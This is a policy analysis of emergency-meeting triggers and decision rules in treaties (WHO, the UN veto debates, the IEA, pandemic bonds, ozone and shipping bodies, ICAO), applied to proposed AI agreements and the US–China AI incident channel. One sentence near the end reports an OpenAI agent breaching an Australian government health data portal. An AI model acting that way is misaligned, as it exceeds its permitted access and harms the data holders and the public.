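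The quick declaration did not contain the epidemic in Congo. By 24 November WHO had counted over 12,000 cases and 5,900 deaths, according to Xinhua's *WHO updates Ebola response recommendations, urging better security and faster research* (2026). The Congolese epidemic of 2018–20, over which WHO waited almost a year to declare an emergency, had 3,481 cases. Daily Sabah's *DRC's Ebola crisis deepens as WHO maintains international emergency* describes attacks on health workers, missing supplies and staff who had gone unpaid since August. The Straits Times reported in May that WHO had lost about a fifth of its budget. The virus had also been circulating for some time before anyone detected it, so even a declaration within two days came late in the outbreak.

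Uganda received the same warning on the same day and had far fewer cases to trace. WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) reports that, when the committee met on 18 August, Uganda had found no new cases since 16 July. The committee praised Uganda's rapid control of the disease but expressed grave concern about Congo. At its third meeting, on 17 November, it again advised continuing the emergency, and Tedros agreed.

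## Triggers that work without a request

Some agreements name an event or a numerical threshold that automatically starts the convening process, so no government has to ask for a meeting, gather supporters or accuse a powerful country by name. But drafters have to guess what an emergency will look like.

| Arrangement | Trigger | Who establishes it | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN General Assembly resolution 76/262 | A veto in the Security Council | Nobody needs to, because the vote is on record | A debate within ten working days |
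| Open Skies Treaty | A party's notice that it will withdraw | The two depositaries, when they receive the notice | A conference 30 to 60 days later |
| International Energy Program | A 7% loss of oil supply | The secretariat | Cuts in oil consumption, and sharing of the available oil |
| Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility | Preset figures for cases, deaths and spread | A private calculation agent | An insurance payment for poor countries |

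### A veto in the Security Council

Each of the Security Council's five permanent members can veto a resolution by voting against it. Since April 2022, the UN General Assembly's *Standing mandate for a General Assembly debate when a veto is cast* (2022) has required the president of the Assembly, in which all UN members sit, to convene a debate on the situation concerned within ten working days of a veto. The state that cast the veto may speak first, and the Assembly invites the Council to submit a special report at least 72 hours before the debate. No debate is required if the Assembly is meeting in an emergency special session on the same situation.

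United Nations University's *The Veto Initiative* (2024), updated in August 2026, lists 20 vetoes under the rule. Fourteen led to a debate, and the Assembly took up the other six in emergency special sessions. At least two more debates followed in the autumn of 2026, on sanctions against Iran and on Western Sahara. Other counts differ. Baerbock (2026), then the Assembly's president, called the debate of 16 April 2026 the 21st meeting under the initiative.

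The trigger has worked reliably. Each of the 14 debates opened 8 to 18 days after the veto that prompted it, and the longest gap included Christmas and New Year. The rule also applies to the states that supported it. France, Britain and the United States were among its 83 co-sponsors, according to the United Nations, and four of the 14 debates concerned American vetoes. A small country would have needed some courage to request those four debates.

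None of the 14 debates produced a resolution, although the Assembly adopted resolutions in some of the emergency special sessions. Assembly resolutions carry political weight but generally have no legal force, as UN News' *General Assembly debates Security Council’s rising veto use* (2024) explains. The debates do make states explain themselves. In April 2026, after Russia and China vetoed a draft on shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, Russia's delegate argued that the text would have been a "carte blanche" for further attacks, according to Anews' *UN General Assembly debates Strait of Hormuz closure after China, Russia veto* (2026). In October the Assembly's next president, Khalilur Rahman, conceded that the initiative "cannot substitute for effective Security Council action", as quoted in Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026).

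In the Western Sahara case, the debate came too late to affect the immediate outcome. Russia vetoed a draft renewing the UN mission there on 30 October 2026, one day before the mission's mandate ran out. According to local reports cited in The Rio Times' *Russia Faces UN Assembly Over Sahara Veto*, a UN team started winding down the mission on 1 November. The Assembly met on 10 November, three days before its deadline. Gaston argues in *Beyond the Veto* that the Assembly could still use its own powers to preserve some of the mission's work. If a measure has a known expiry date, drafters could require the meeting to take place before that date, rather than only setting a time limit that runs from the vote.

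The rule also doesn't require the Assembly to meet when a permanent member threatens to veto a draft and its sponsors drop it, because nobody has cast a veto.

### Notice of withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty

The Open Skies Treaty, signed in 1992, lets its parties fly unarmed observation aircraft over each other's territory. When a party gives notice that it will leave, Article XV requires Canada and Hungary, the depositaries, to convene a conference of all the parties between 30 and 60 days after they receive the notice (text published by the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library). A state must give at least six months' notice, so it is still a party when the conference takes place, and the others then have about four months to persuade it to stay.

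The United States gave notice of withdrawal on 22 May 2020, according to Open Nuclear Network's *An Open Question*. The conference therefore had to open between 21 June and 21 July, and the parties met in July. Russia gave notice in June 2021, and the parties met again the following month. Both states still left the treaty, the United States on 22 November 2020 and Russia in December 2021.

A government has usually decided to leave by the time it sends formal notice of withdrawal. Davis recounts in *The withdrawal of the United States from the Treaty on Open Skies* that the United States had been threatening to leave since at least October 2019, and the Russian violations it cited were older. The conference is limited to considering "the effect of the withdrawal on this Treaty", which helps the remaining parties plan for flights and costs without the departing state more than it helps prevent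 the withdrawal. A drafter who wants the parties to meet while a dispute is still open would need an earlier trigger, such as a state's announcement that it is suspending one of its duties.

### A seven per cent loss of oil

The International Energy Agency (IEA) dates from 1974, when oil-importing countries wanted protection against another supply crisis. Its founding treaty contains a trigger that leads directly to binding measures. Likumi.lv's *Agreement on an International Energy Program* gives the text with amendments to 2022. There are three thresholds, all measured against average daily consumption over an earlier period of four quarters:

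- If the group loses oil supplies equal to 7% of its consumption, or can reasonably expect to, every country must cut its consumption by 7% and the members share the available oil.
- At a loss of 12%, the required cut rises to 10%.
- If a loss of supply cuts one country's consumption by more than 7%, that country bears the first 7% itself and the others make up the rest.

The process begins when the secretariat finds that a loss has occurred or is likely. It must consult oil companies before making that finding. Each later step has a time limit.

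| Step | Latest day after the finding |
|---|---|
| The Management Committee, on which every government sits, meets to check the data | 2 |
| The committee reports to the Governing Board | 4 |
| The Governing Board, which also includes every government, meets | 6 |
| The Board's time to stop or change the measures runs out | 8 |
| Countries put the measures into effect | 23 |

The measures go ahead without the Board's approval unless a special majority votes to stop them, activate them only in part or set another date. When a loss affects the whole group, stopping them takes both 60% of the combined votes, which are weighted partly by oil consumption, and 68 of the 90 general votes. Each of the 30 countries in the voting table has three general votes, so at least 23 must vote to stop the measures, and any eight can ensure that they go ahead. When the loss affects one country, stopping the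 help takes 27 of the 30. Abstentions and absences make action more likely, because the number of votes needed to stop it stays the same.

If the secretariat makes no finding, the default is no action unless the Board votes by majority that the conditions exist. Any country may ask the secretariat for a finding. If there is none after 72 hours, the country can take the matter to the Management Committee and then to the Board, which must meet within about nine days of the original request. The staff's judgment therefore matters a great deal, even though the system looks automatic. In the same oil shortage, eight countries can secure action if the secretariat has made a finding, but not if it has not.

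Emergency measures under the treaty end in the same way. When the secretariat finds that the loss has fallen below the threshold, the measures stop unless a special majority votes to keep them.

### Why governments prefer to release stocks by agreement

In practice, the IEA's members have responded to crises by agreeing on stock releases case by case. AzerNEWS's *IEA nations agree to release 400 million barrels of oil* reports six such releases since 1974, including those after the Gulf War, Hurricane Katrina and the Libyan crisis.

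The sixth collective release followed the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Oil exports through the Strait of Hormuz had averaged 20 million barrels a day in 2025, but fell to less than a tenth of their earlier level. The IEA's Executive Director, Fatih Birol, called an extraordinary meeting, and on 11 March the 32 members unanimously agreed to release 400 million barrels, the most they had ever released together. Four days later, the agency said stocks in Asia and Oceania were available immediately and those in Europe and the Americas would follow at the end of the month (Newsmax's *IEA* (2026)).

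Several features of the treaty probably explain the preference:

- The automatic measures are painful. A government would have to make its own citizens use less oil and might have to pass supplies to other countries, whereas a stock release puts more oil on the market.
- Countries can tailor a release to their circumstances. In March 2026, governments in the Americas pledged 172.2 million barrels from their own stocks, while European governments pledged only 32.7 million and left most of Europe's share to industry.
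- Members can act on a loss below 7%, or on a price shock. The price of oil rose from about $70 a barrel before the war to nearly $120, according to KIOS's *Countries agree to a historic release of stockpiled oil* (2026), but the treaty's thresholds count only supply and consumption.
- A release does not depend on a formal finding, which is harder to make than the 7% figure suggests. The IEA's published documents include a letter of June 1980, more than five years after the treaty, on the procedures for making one.

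The members' discretionary response in 2026 was fairly quick. They agreed 11 days after the war began, while the treaty allows at most eight days from a finding to a confirmed activation. The first stocks were available sooner than the treaty's 15-day limit for putting measures into effect would require. The members could also adjust the plan later, and on 7 October they agreed to speed up deliveries from the March release and prioritize diesel, according to UA.News' *IEA accelerates oil reserve release amid tight diesel market*.

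This record is weaker evidence for an AI agreement than it may seem, because the IEA's members are mostly large consumers of oil with a shared interest in lower prices, so unanimity came easily. In an AI emergency, the state that hosts the developer may want no restriction, and under a unanimity rule it could block one. Measures that take effect by default are most valuable when such a state has a vote. The IEA's automatic measures may also encourage agreement by giving members a fallback, although the 2026 release does not prove this.

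### Outbreak figures that release money

The World Bank launched the Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility in 2016, after the slow response to Ebola in West Africa. One part of it, the insurance window, paid out only when an outbreak reached preset figures. Investors who bought the Bank's "pandemic bonds" stood to lose money if that happened. World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) lists the conditions for a coronavirus, all of which had to be met:

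- at least 250 cases in total, counted on a rolling basis
- at least 250 deaths in the countries that the Bank lends to
- at least 12 weeks since the outbreak began
- laboratory confirmation of more than 20% of cases
- at least 20 deaths in each of two or more countries
- exponential growth in the number of cases in the countries that the Bank lends to

The insurance did not pay for the Ebola epidemic that began in Congo in 2018 because too few people died in a second country. According to ContagionLive's *Contagion Connect podcast tackles pandemic bonds*, an Ebola outbreak could trigger a first payment of $45 million only if it killed at least 250 people and at least 20 people died outside the country where it started. The disease reached Uganda but killed very few people there. GlobalCapital's *Pandemic bonds failings don't invalidate ILS yet* reported 2,169 deaths and no payout.

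Critics called the terms too strict and too favourable to investors. The trade publication Artemis replied that the facility existed for pandemics and that an outbreak in one country fell outside its purpose. Both points are fair, since the trigger worked as the contract required but did not cover the emergency health officials faced. The facility's separate cash window, where a steering body made the decisions, gave $50 million for the same epidemic in 2019.

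COVID-19 did meet the conditions, but slowly. The last of them, exponential growth, was first met on 31 March 2020, two months after WHO declared an emergency. AIR Worldwide, which did the calculations, also needed the following week's figures, so its report is dated 16 April. On 27 April the steering body divided $195.84 million among 64 countries, and the last of the money reached them by the end of September. The money came fairly early in the pandemic for the poorest countries, which had only 0.62% of the world's reported cases when the conditions were met, but a 12-week wait is still hard to defend in an emergency fund. The Bank did not renew the insurance when it ended in July 2020.

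### Events, quantities and defaults

Judging by the record, events make better triggers for a meeting than quantities do. A veto or a withdrawal notice has a date, many governments can observe it, and nobody can seriously deny that it happened. But an event may come late in a dispute or, like a threatened veto, leave no formal trace.

A trigger based on a measured quantity can detect a danger that grows gradually, but the figures take time to collect, and the threshold may suit the last crisis better than the next one. Each added condition can also block the response, as the requirement for deaths in a second country did during the Ebola outbreak in Congo.

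Whoever supplies the figures can also affect the result. The pandemic facility had an independent party do the calculations, but the data came through WHO, which depends largely on reports from governments. A country with few laboratories could have a severe outbreak but too few confirmed cases to meet the trigger. The IEA treaty handles this better because it requires governments to send the secretariat data on supply, consumption and stocks at all times, and to make oil companies provide the necessary information. An AI agreement that relied on measurements of models would need a similar duty to provide data.

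The default should depend on how disruptive the response is. Automatic action disrupts little if the trigger only brings governments together. It is riskier when the response restricts companies or moves money. In those cases, the parties should agree on the exact measure beforehand and allow a short period for stopping it, as the IEA treaty does.

An automatic trigger also needs a second route for emergencies that its drafters did not foresee. Congo received money from the cash window because its government could request it. If an automatic trigger had replaced requests altogether, Congo would have had to wait until 20 people had died outside the country.

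## What an extraordinary session can decide, and how soon it binds

The parties can adopt only what their treaty and rules allow, however the session is convened. They might issue a non-binding statement, take a decision that applies the same day, or adopt an amendment that enters into force 14 years later. Results with more legal weight usually take longer to bind, but there are exceptions a drafter can copy.

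### Statements and decisions under existing powers

A statement or recommendation has political effect as soon as the parties adopt it, usually by consensus, but it creates no legal duty. The IAEA's Board adopted a resolution on Ukraine a week after Russia's invasion in 2022. Parties may fail to agree even on a statement, as happened at the 2007 CFE conference.

A decision can bind immediately if the treaty already gives the parties the power to take it. The OPCW's members used existing powers in 2018 when they told the secretariat to identify the perpetrators of attacks in Syria. Under the ozone rules published by the UNEP Ozone Secretariat, a substantive decision needs two thirds of the parties present and voting, and abstentions do not count.

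The parties to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that controls ozone-depleting substances, held an extraordinary meeting in 2004 to decide on exemptions for methyl bromide, a gas that farmers used as a pesticide. Developed countries had to phase it out by 1 January 2005, except for "critical uses" that the parties approved. The parties could not agree on the exemptions at their regular meeting in Nairobi in November 2003, so they met again in Montreal from 24 to 26 March 2004 and approved exemptions for 11 countries for 2005. Governments did not have to ratify the decision, because the Protocol already let the parties grant exemptions.

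In that case, the ban would have applied in full if the meeting had reached no decision. This default encouraged agreement, because the countries that wanted exemptions had the most to lose from a failed meeting.

### Changes that bind without ratification

Article 2(9) of the Montreal Protocol lets the parties tighten limits on substances the treaty already controls. If they cannot reach consensus, such an "adjustment" needs two thirds of the votes cast, including a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. The adjustment then binds every party, even those that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after the depositary sends formal notice.

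The parties need an amendment to add a new substance, and an amendment binds only the states that ratify it. A meeting in London in June 1990 adopted adjustments as well as an amendment. The adjustments took effect on 7 March 1991 and the amendment on 10 August 1992, 17 months later.

Parties must receive a proposed adjustment six months before the meeting, so the process is fast only after the vote. An AI agreement could make adjustments binding in the same way but shorten the notice to a few weeks, at least for a technical annex such as a list of capability thresholds.

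The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, uses tacit acceptance to change the annexes of MARPOL, its treaty on pollution from ships. Once two thirds of the parties voting have adopted a change, all parties are deemed to accept it unless enough of them object. LISCR's *IMO MEPC/ES.2 Meeting Summary* (2025), from the company that runs Liberia's ship registry, gives the blocking threshold as one third of the parties, or parties with half of the world's shipping tonnage. The change enters into force no earlier than 16 months after adoption, which is slow for an emergency but lets shipowners know the date in advance.

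### Article 3 bis: an amendment that took 14 years

On 31 August 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007, killing all 269 people on board. ICAO's members held an extraordinary Assembly in Montreal, and on 10 May 1984 they adopted Article 3 bis, an amendment to the Chicago Convention that requires states to refrain from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight. The vote was unanimous, but the amendment needed 102 ratifications to take effect, according to ICAO's *Amendment of Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1984). It entered into force on 1 October 1998.

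The session therefore produced a text in about eight months, but governments took more than 14 years to bring it into force. ICAO's *Protocol Relating to an Amendment to the Convention on International Civil Aviation* lists 164 of ICAO's 193 members as parties to the amendment. LatestLaws (2023) reported that India's cabinet approved ratification only in February 2023.

Other amendments to the same convention show how much the delay can vary. The dates come from ICAO's published ratification records and, for the 1961 amendment, from LegaCarta's *Protocol Relating to an Amendment to the Convention on International Civil Aviation*.

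| Amendment to the Chicago Convention | Signed | In force | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 50(a), size of the Council | 21 June 1961 | 17 July 1962 | 1 year 1 month |
| Article 56, size of the Air Navigation Commission | 7 July 1971 | 19 December 1974 | 3 years 5 months |
| Article 83 bis, safety duties for leased aircraft | 6 October 1980 | 20 June 1997 | 16 years 8 months |
| Article 3 bis, weapons against civil aircraft | 10 May 1984 | 1 October 1998 | 14 years 5 months |
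| Article 56, size of the Air Navigation Commission | 6 October 1989 | 18 April 2005 | 15 years 6 months |

The later amendments probably took longer because ICAO's membership had grown, which raised the number of ratifications needed, and because few parliaments treated them as urgent. Many lawyers also thought that customary law already forbade attacks on airliners, which gave governments less reason to hurry with Article 3 bis. Calling a special session does not explain the difference, since the 1961 amendment and Article 3 bis both came from extraordinary Assemblies. Political controversy does not explain it either, since the 1989 amendment only enlarged a technical commission and took longer than Article 3 bis.

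Article 3 bis was still useful before 1998, because the unanimous vote put every participating government on record. But if the amendment had created a new duty, such as a requirement to share radar data, that duty would have bound no state for those 14 years.

### New treaties and bargains under a deadline

A new treaty can bind states sooner than an amendment to an old one, because its drafters choose how many states must consent before it takes effect. The convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, drafted after Chernobyl, took effect about a month after it was adopted, though it bound only the states that joined.

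The Universal Postal Union (UPU), the United Nations agency for international mail, quickly reached a deal in 2019 because a member was about to leave. In October 2018 the United States gave a year's notice of withdrawal. It objected to the rates that postal services pay each other for delivering foreign mail, which made small packets from China cheap to send. The UPU held an extraordinary congress in Geneva from 24 to 26 September 2019, about three weeks before the withdrawal would have taken effect. The United States stayed after members agreed that countries receiving large volumes of mail could start setting their own rates in July 2020, and that others could follow in stages from 2021.

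If the session had failed, the United States would have had to arrange mail delivery with other countries separately, and the remaining members would have lost common rules with one of their largest partners. An extraordinary session shortly before a withdrawal takes effect can save an agreement, but it also rewards the state that threatened to leave. A small country that gave the same notice would probably have obtained much less.

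### The shipping session that ended without a decision

The IMO's Marine Environment Protection Committee met in extraordinary session in London from 14 to 17 October 2025. It was due to adopt the Net-Zero Framework, a set of MARPOL amendments that combined a fuel standard with a charge on ships' greenhouse gas emissions (IMO (2025)). The committee had approved the draft in April. Members had planned the extra session so that the rules could enter into force late in 2027, not because of a sudden emergency.

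The members could not agree on how the rules should take effect. The draft relied on tacit acceptance, but some members proposed explicit acceptance, under which two thirds of the parties, with half of world tonnage, would have to notify the IMO that they agreed. The draft also contained fixed dates, starting with a first monitoring year beginning on 1 January 2028. *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025), by the shipowners' association BIMCO, explains that under explicit acceptance, some of those dates could have passed before the rules entered into force, if they ever did.

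The members never voted on the procedure. Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn the session for a year, and the motion passed by 57 votes to 49, according to DNV's *Decision on the IMO Net-Zero Framework delayed for one year*. Adjourning took only a simple majority, while adopting the framework required two thirds, which would have been 71 votes if the same 106 states had voted.

The adjournment also delayed three uncontroversial changes in the amendments, including one to create an emission control area in the North-East Atlantic. LISCR notes that members had agreed in principle to set up a new sub-committee and had agreed on a work plan, subject to the framework's adoption. But no official record of the discussions could appear until the session resumed and finished.

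The committee then spent more than a year trying to complete the session:

- At its regular session from 27 April to 1 May 2026, it set up further working-group talks and scheduled the extraordinary session to resume on 4 December, subject to discussion at the next regular session (MarineLink's *IMO Progresses Net Zero Framework* (2026)). It also adopted the North-East Atlantic area separately. inforMARE's *The vote on the IMO's Net-Zero Framework is postponed again* (2026) gives 1 September 2027 as the date of entry into force.
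- On 30 November 2026 the regular committee extended its own meeting to include 4 December. The extraordinary session stayed adjourned, according to Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026). The regular committee could not simply adopt the framework itself, because the IMO had circulated the amendments for adoption at the extraordinary session.
- On 3 December Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) reported that the closing plenary had approved a weaker text as the basis for further talks in April 2027. Schuler (2026), in *IMO Net-Zero Framework Faces Major Overhaul as Climate Talks Stall Again*, published earlier the same day, described the outcome as still subject to approval of the committee's report on 4 December. He also noted that members had yet to decide whether to reconvene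 the extraordinary session.

Both reports expect the rules to take effect in 2029 at the earliest. Procedure accounts for much of that delay. The IMO's Secretary-General, Arsenio Dominguez, said that substantive changes "have to be recirculated for six months before adoption" (quoted in Cyprus Mail, *IMO chief warns of another six-month delay as shipping rules could slip*, 2026). If members settled a new text in April 2027, they could adopt it in October, and it could enter into force through tacit acceptance in about February 2029.

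Unlike the methyl bromide and postal meetings, this session had a default that suited the opponents. If it ended without a decision, ships would face no new charge, so governments that disliked the framework had little reason to compromise, and its supporters were the ones who lost time.

A drafter can reduce this risk by writing the acceptance procedure into the treaty, so that nobody can reopen the procedure at the session. The rules could also require a two-thirds vote for any adjournment longer than a few days, and let the next regular meeting take up any unfinished business. Dates in the measure should be counted from its entry into force, since fixed calendar dates can force the parties to reopen the text after a delay.

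### Limits on the agenda

An extraordinary session can usually deal only with the matter for which a party requested it. Rule 13 of the ozone rules limits the provisional agenda to the items in the request, and the secretariat must send that agenda out with the invitation. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar rule.

This protects governments from having to decide on subjects they have not prepared for. It also makes the wording of the request important. If a state asks for a meeting on "the incident of 3 May", others may object when it proposes a general rule on such incidents. The states that requested the 2018 session on chemical weapons worded their agenda item broadly enough to allow a decision on the secretariat's powers.

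Parties could argue that an extraordinary meeting can add items to its agenda despite the limit in the ozone rules. Rule 13 restricts only the provisional agenda, and Rule 12 lets a meeting add items that it considers urgent and important when it adopts its agenda. A drafter who wants a firm limit should state the majority needed to add an item.

Other rules limit what the parties can do even with an item on the agenda:

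- Parties must receive a proposed amendment at least six months before the meeting. Since an extraordinary meeting has to take place within 90 days of reaching the required support, it could adopt one only if the proposal was already in circulation.
- The secretariat must report on the administrative and financial implications of each item of substance. Unless the meeting decides otherwise, it must then wait 48 hours before considering the item.
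- If a party questions whether the meeting has the power to adopt a proposal, the meeting must vote on that question first.
- An unfinished item from an ordinary meeting normally passes to the next ordinary meeting, but the rules have no equivalent for an extraordinary one. The IMO's experience shows why that gap matters.

A motion to adjourn also takes precedence over proposals under the ozone rules. The president hears at most four speakers, including the proposer, and then puts the motion to a vote. An opponent of a measure could therefore end an ozone meeting much as Saudi Arabia ended the IMO session, if a simple majority supported the motion.

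### What powers a conference has

A conference of the parties has the powers its treaty gives it, and perhaps others the treaty implies. The International Law Commission (2014), a UN body of experts that drafts and clarifies international law, notes that a treaty may set out these powers in general clauses, specific provisions or both. Its example is Article 7(2) of the climate convention, which requires the conference to make the decisions "necessary to promote the effective implementation of the Convention" and then lists 13 tasks.

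Lawyers disagree about how much a treaty conference can do beyond what its treaty says. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held that the United Nations has powers not written in its Charter if they are essential to its duties. Churchill and Ulfstein, in *Autonomous Institutional Arrangements in Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, argue that treaty conferences resemble international organisations, so this doctrine of implied powers is easier to apply to them. They point out that these bodies exist to develop a treaty's rules and supervise compliance.

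The opposing argument is that a conference is a periodic meeting of states, which agreed only to the text they ratified. A parliament may have approved the treaty because it gave the conference no power to impose charges or bans by majority vote. If two thirds of the parties can later infer such a power, the parliament's consent loses much of its value.

*The New International Law-Makers* (Wiersema, 2009) shows that the distinction between binding and non-binding acts does not fully describe what conferences do. A formal amendment binds a state only after that state consents. Many other decisions take effect without every party's consent and without an opt-out, and they can influence what the treaty's existing obligations require. For example, a decision on how to report emissions may determine in practice whether a state has met a duty to report.

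This problem came up in the shipping talks, where several delegations argued in November 2026 that mandatory contributions fall outside the MARPOL annex, Ship & Bunker reported. The IMO's legal division had advised that the parties could include them if they decided to, according to BIMCO. A plain conference decision to collect money would have been much harder to defend than an amendment, which at least gives states a chance to object.

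Implied powers are probably safest for procedural matters, such as requesting information, creating an expert group or setting a format for reports. A session that uses them to prohibit an activity or demand payment will face a serious legal challenge, and states that dislike the measure will have a respectable reason not to comply. Drafters of an AI agreement should therefore write any power to restrict developers into the text, even if they expect the parties to use it rarely.

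### When a decision counts as an agreed interpretation

The parties can also use a session to agree on what an existing rule means. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, anyone interpreting a treaty must take such an agreement into account. No ratification is needed, which is useful in an emergency. For example, the parties to an AI agreement could agree that "serious incident" includes a near miss.

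UN General Assembly's *Subsequent agreements and subsequent practice in relation to the interpretation of treaties* (2019) contains the International Law Commission's final conclusions on when a decision counts as an agreed interpretation of a treaty. It counts insofar as it "expresses agreement in substance between the parties" about the treaty's meaning, regardless of its form or the voting procedure. The agreement need not be legally binding, but the parties must share an understanding that they are aware of and accept.

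A majority vote is therefore poor evidence that the parties agree on an interpretation. The International Law Commission explains that there is no agreement while the parties' positions conflict. In its 2014 judgment on whaling in the Antarctic, the International Court of Justice declined to treat certain resolutions of the International Whaling Commission as an agreed interpretation, partly because Japan had not supported them. Even consensus may not be enough if a party lets the text pass but says it reads the treaty differently.

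A decision that fails this test can still be valid if the treaty gives the meeting power to take it. Supporters of the OPCW's 2018 decision, which 24 states opposed, can defend it on this ground. The Commission also treats OPCW and ICAO meetings separately from other conferences because their members act as part of an international organisation, whose own practice may help to interpret its founding treaty.

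Interpretation can stretch a text only so far. The conclusions presume that parties intend to interpret their treaty, not amend it, and note that states have not generally recognised amendment through later practice. Parties could clarify the word "incident" through interpretation, but if the treaty requires only reports, they could not use interpretation to add a duty to stop training a model.

### Shortening the gap between decision and effect

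The surest way to act quickly is to delegate the power in advance. States ratify the treaty once, including a list of measures that a session or board may adopt later. The methyl bromide exemptions worked this way, as do the oil-sharing measures in the IEA's founding treaty. National parliaments will accept such a clause more readily if it names the measures, the conditions and their maximum duration. But drafters may leave out the measure that a new emergency requires.

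States can apply amendments and new treaties provisionally before they enter into force, as the Chernobyl convention on early notification allowed. Article 25 of the Vienna Convention permits this if the text provides for it or the states otherwise agree. A state can normally stop by notifying the others that it does not intend to join. Provisional application is less useful where a country's constitution prevents the government from applying new duties without parliament, so some important states may stay outside the arrangement at first.

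Under tacit acceptance, a government that does nothing is bound by a change, whereas under ordinary ratification it is not. If the treaty also lets each state opt out, as WHO's health regulations do, an objector can escape the change without stopping it for everyone else. In an AI agreement, this could leave the host of a leading developer outside the measure that concerns it. Under a rule like MARPOL's, which blocks a change if states representing a set share of the parties or the industry object, a few large states may be able to stop the change for everyone.

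States may also accept an interim measure more easily if it lapses on a fixed date, as WHO's temporary recommendations do. In 1944, governments set up a provisional aviation organisation to operate until the Chicago Convention took effect. The *Interim Agreement on International Civil Aviation* (Lawphil) limits that period to three years and lets any ten member states call an extraordinary Assembly.

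An interim measure can also avoid a dispute about precedent. According to the conclusions published by the UN General Assembly, parties take no position on what a treaty means if they merely agree to a practical arrangement or to stop applying the treaty temporarily. A session could therefore adopt a 60-day arrangement for sharing incident data and state that the arrangement does not affect how any party interprets the treaty.

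The table lists the drafter's choices. The times come from the cases above, and a new agreement could set shorter ones.

| Outcome | Usual majority | Time until it binds | Dated case | What the treaty should settle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement or recommendation | Consensus, or a vote under the body's rules | Does not bind | IAEA Board on Ukraine, March 2022 | Whether a majority can adopt it when consensus fails |
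| Decision within existing powers | Two thirds of those present and voting | Immediately, or on a stated date | Methyl bromide exemptions, March 2004 | Which measures a session may adopt, and when they expire |
| Adjustment of existing limits | Two thirds, including a majority of each group of states | About six months after formal notice | Montreal Protocol adjustments, June 1990 | Which limits the parties may adjust, and a short notice period for proposals |
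| Annex change by tacit acceptance | Two thirds of those present and voting | At least 16 months under MARPOL | North-East Atlantic emission area, spring 2026 | The time for objections, and how many objections block the change |
| Amendment | Two thirds, followed by ratification | 13 months to almost 17 years at ICAO | Article 3 bis, May 1984 | The number of ratifications, and whether states may apply it provisionally |
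| New treaty | Consensus or two thirds, followed by each state's consent | 31 days for the early notification convention | Chernobyl conventions, September 1986 | How few states can bring it into force, and whether signature is enough |

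## What existing and proposed AI arrangements say about urgent meetings

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents, but their published terms give neither government a right to call a meeting after a warning. Most other countries depend on a Council of Europe treaty that is not yet in force and a UN dialogue that began in 2026. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US organisation that studies the dangers of advanced AI, have proposed a much stronger body with the power to change binding limits on AI training.

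### How the US–China channel came about

US President Donald Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed during Trump's visit to China in May 2026 that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Officials met in New York on 20 September. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the United States had proposed that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents that threaten national security, according to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua (2026).

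The White House announced the results on 25 September, and China's State Council published its own version the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), on the site ChinaTechNews, quotes both. Each version describes a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a separate communication channel for incidents, but they differ in two details:

- The American text refers to "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI, while the Chinese text uses "AI".
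- The next exchange was to take place "by November 2026" in the American text and "in November 2026" in the Chinese one. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News (2026) gave a third version, some time in the fourth quarter.

Either difference could cause a dispute in a treaty, though it would matter little in a press release. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than people, so a government that wanted to avoid reporting an accident could argue that the model involved wasn't capable enough to qualify. The parties should agree on one text, or at least one set of definitions and dates.

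### The six questions applied to the dialogue and the channel

The table applies the six questions to the published wording and to Bessent's later remarks.

| Question | US–China dialogue | US–China incident channel |
|---|---|---|
| Who may call | The two governments agree on each round; neither has a stated right to an early one | Either government may send an alert |
| Trigger | A date, November 2026 | An "incident", without a definition |
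| Certification | None | None |
| Deadline | By or in November 2026 | None; Bessent spoke of prompt warnings |
| Powers | To exchange views | To pass on a warning; no stated next step |
| Misuse | No rule | No rule |

The biggest gap is that an alert through the US–China channel does not lead to a meeting of the dialogue. A government that receives a warning cannot oblige the other to explain it or to send officials. Under the Vienna Document, by contrast, a worried state has a right to an explanation and then to a meeting. A similar right would make the channel the first step in convening a meeting.

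The Greek news site InfoCom (2026) noted that the White House had also given no starting date for the channel and had not specified which incidents would justify its use or what information each side would share. Seven weeks later, public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

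EconoTimes also reported that Bessent wanted each side to be able to warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models. A government has little reason to exaggerate an accident that embarrasses one of its own companies, so false alarms are unlikely under this design. The greater risk is that the government says nothing, either because it does not know about the incident or because it prefers not to admit it. A government whose networks are attacked by a foreign AI system may well notice first, so it should be able to use the channel to ask questions as well as to receive warnings.

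The planned US-China AI incident channel does not include other countries. Australia reported that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Even if the channel had been in place and worked perfectly, it would not have obliged anyone to tell Australia about the breach.

### The November talks

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Bessent had said beforehand that the two governments would share methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the meeting, he told CNBC about a different agreement, that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans,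 Bessent says* (2026)). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that the governments did not include this in any written statement. Without a text, neither side can point to agreed words if it later accuses the other of breaking the promise.

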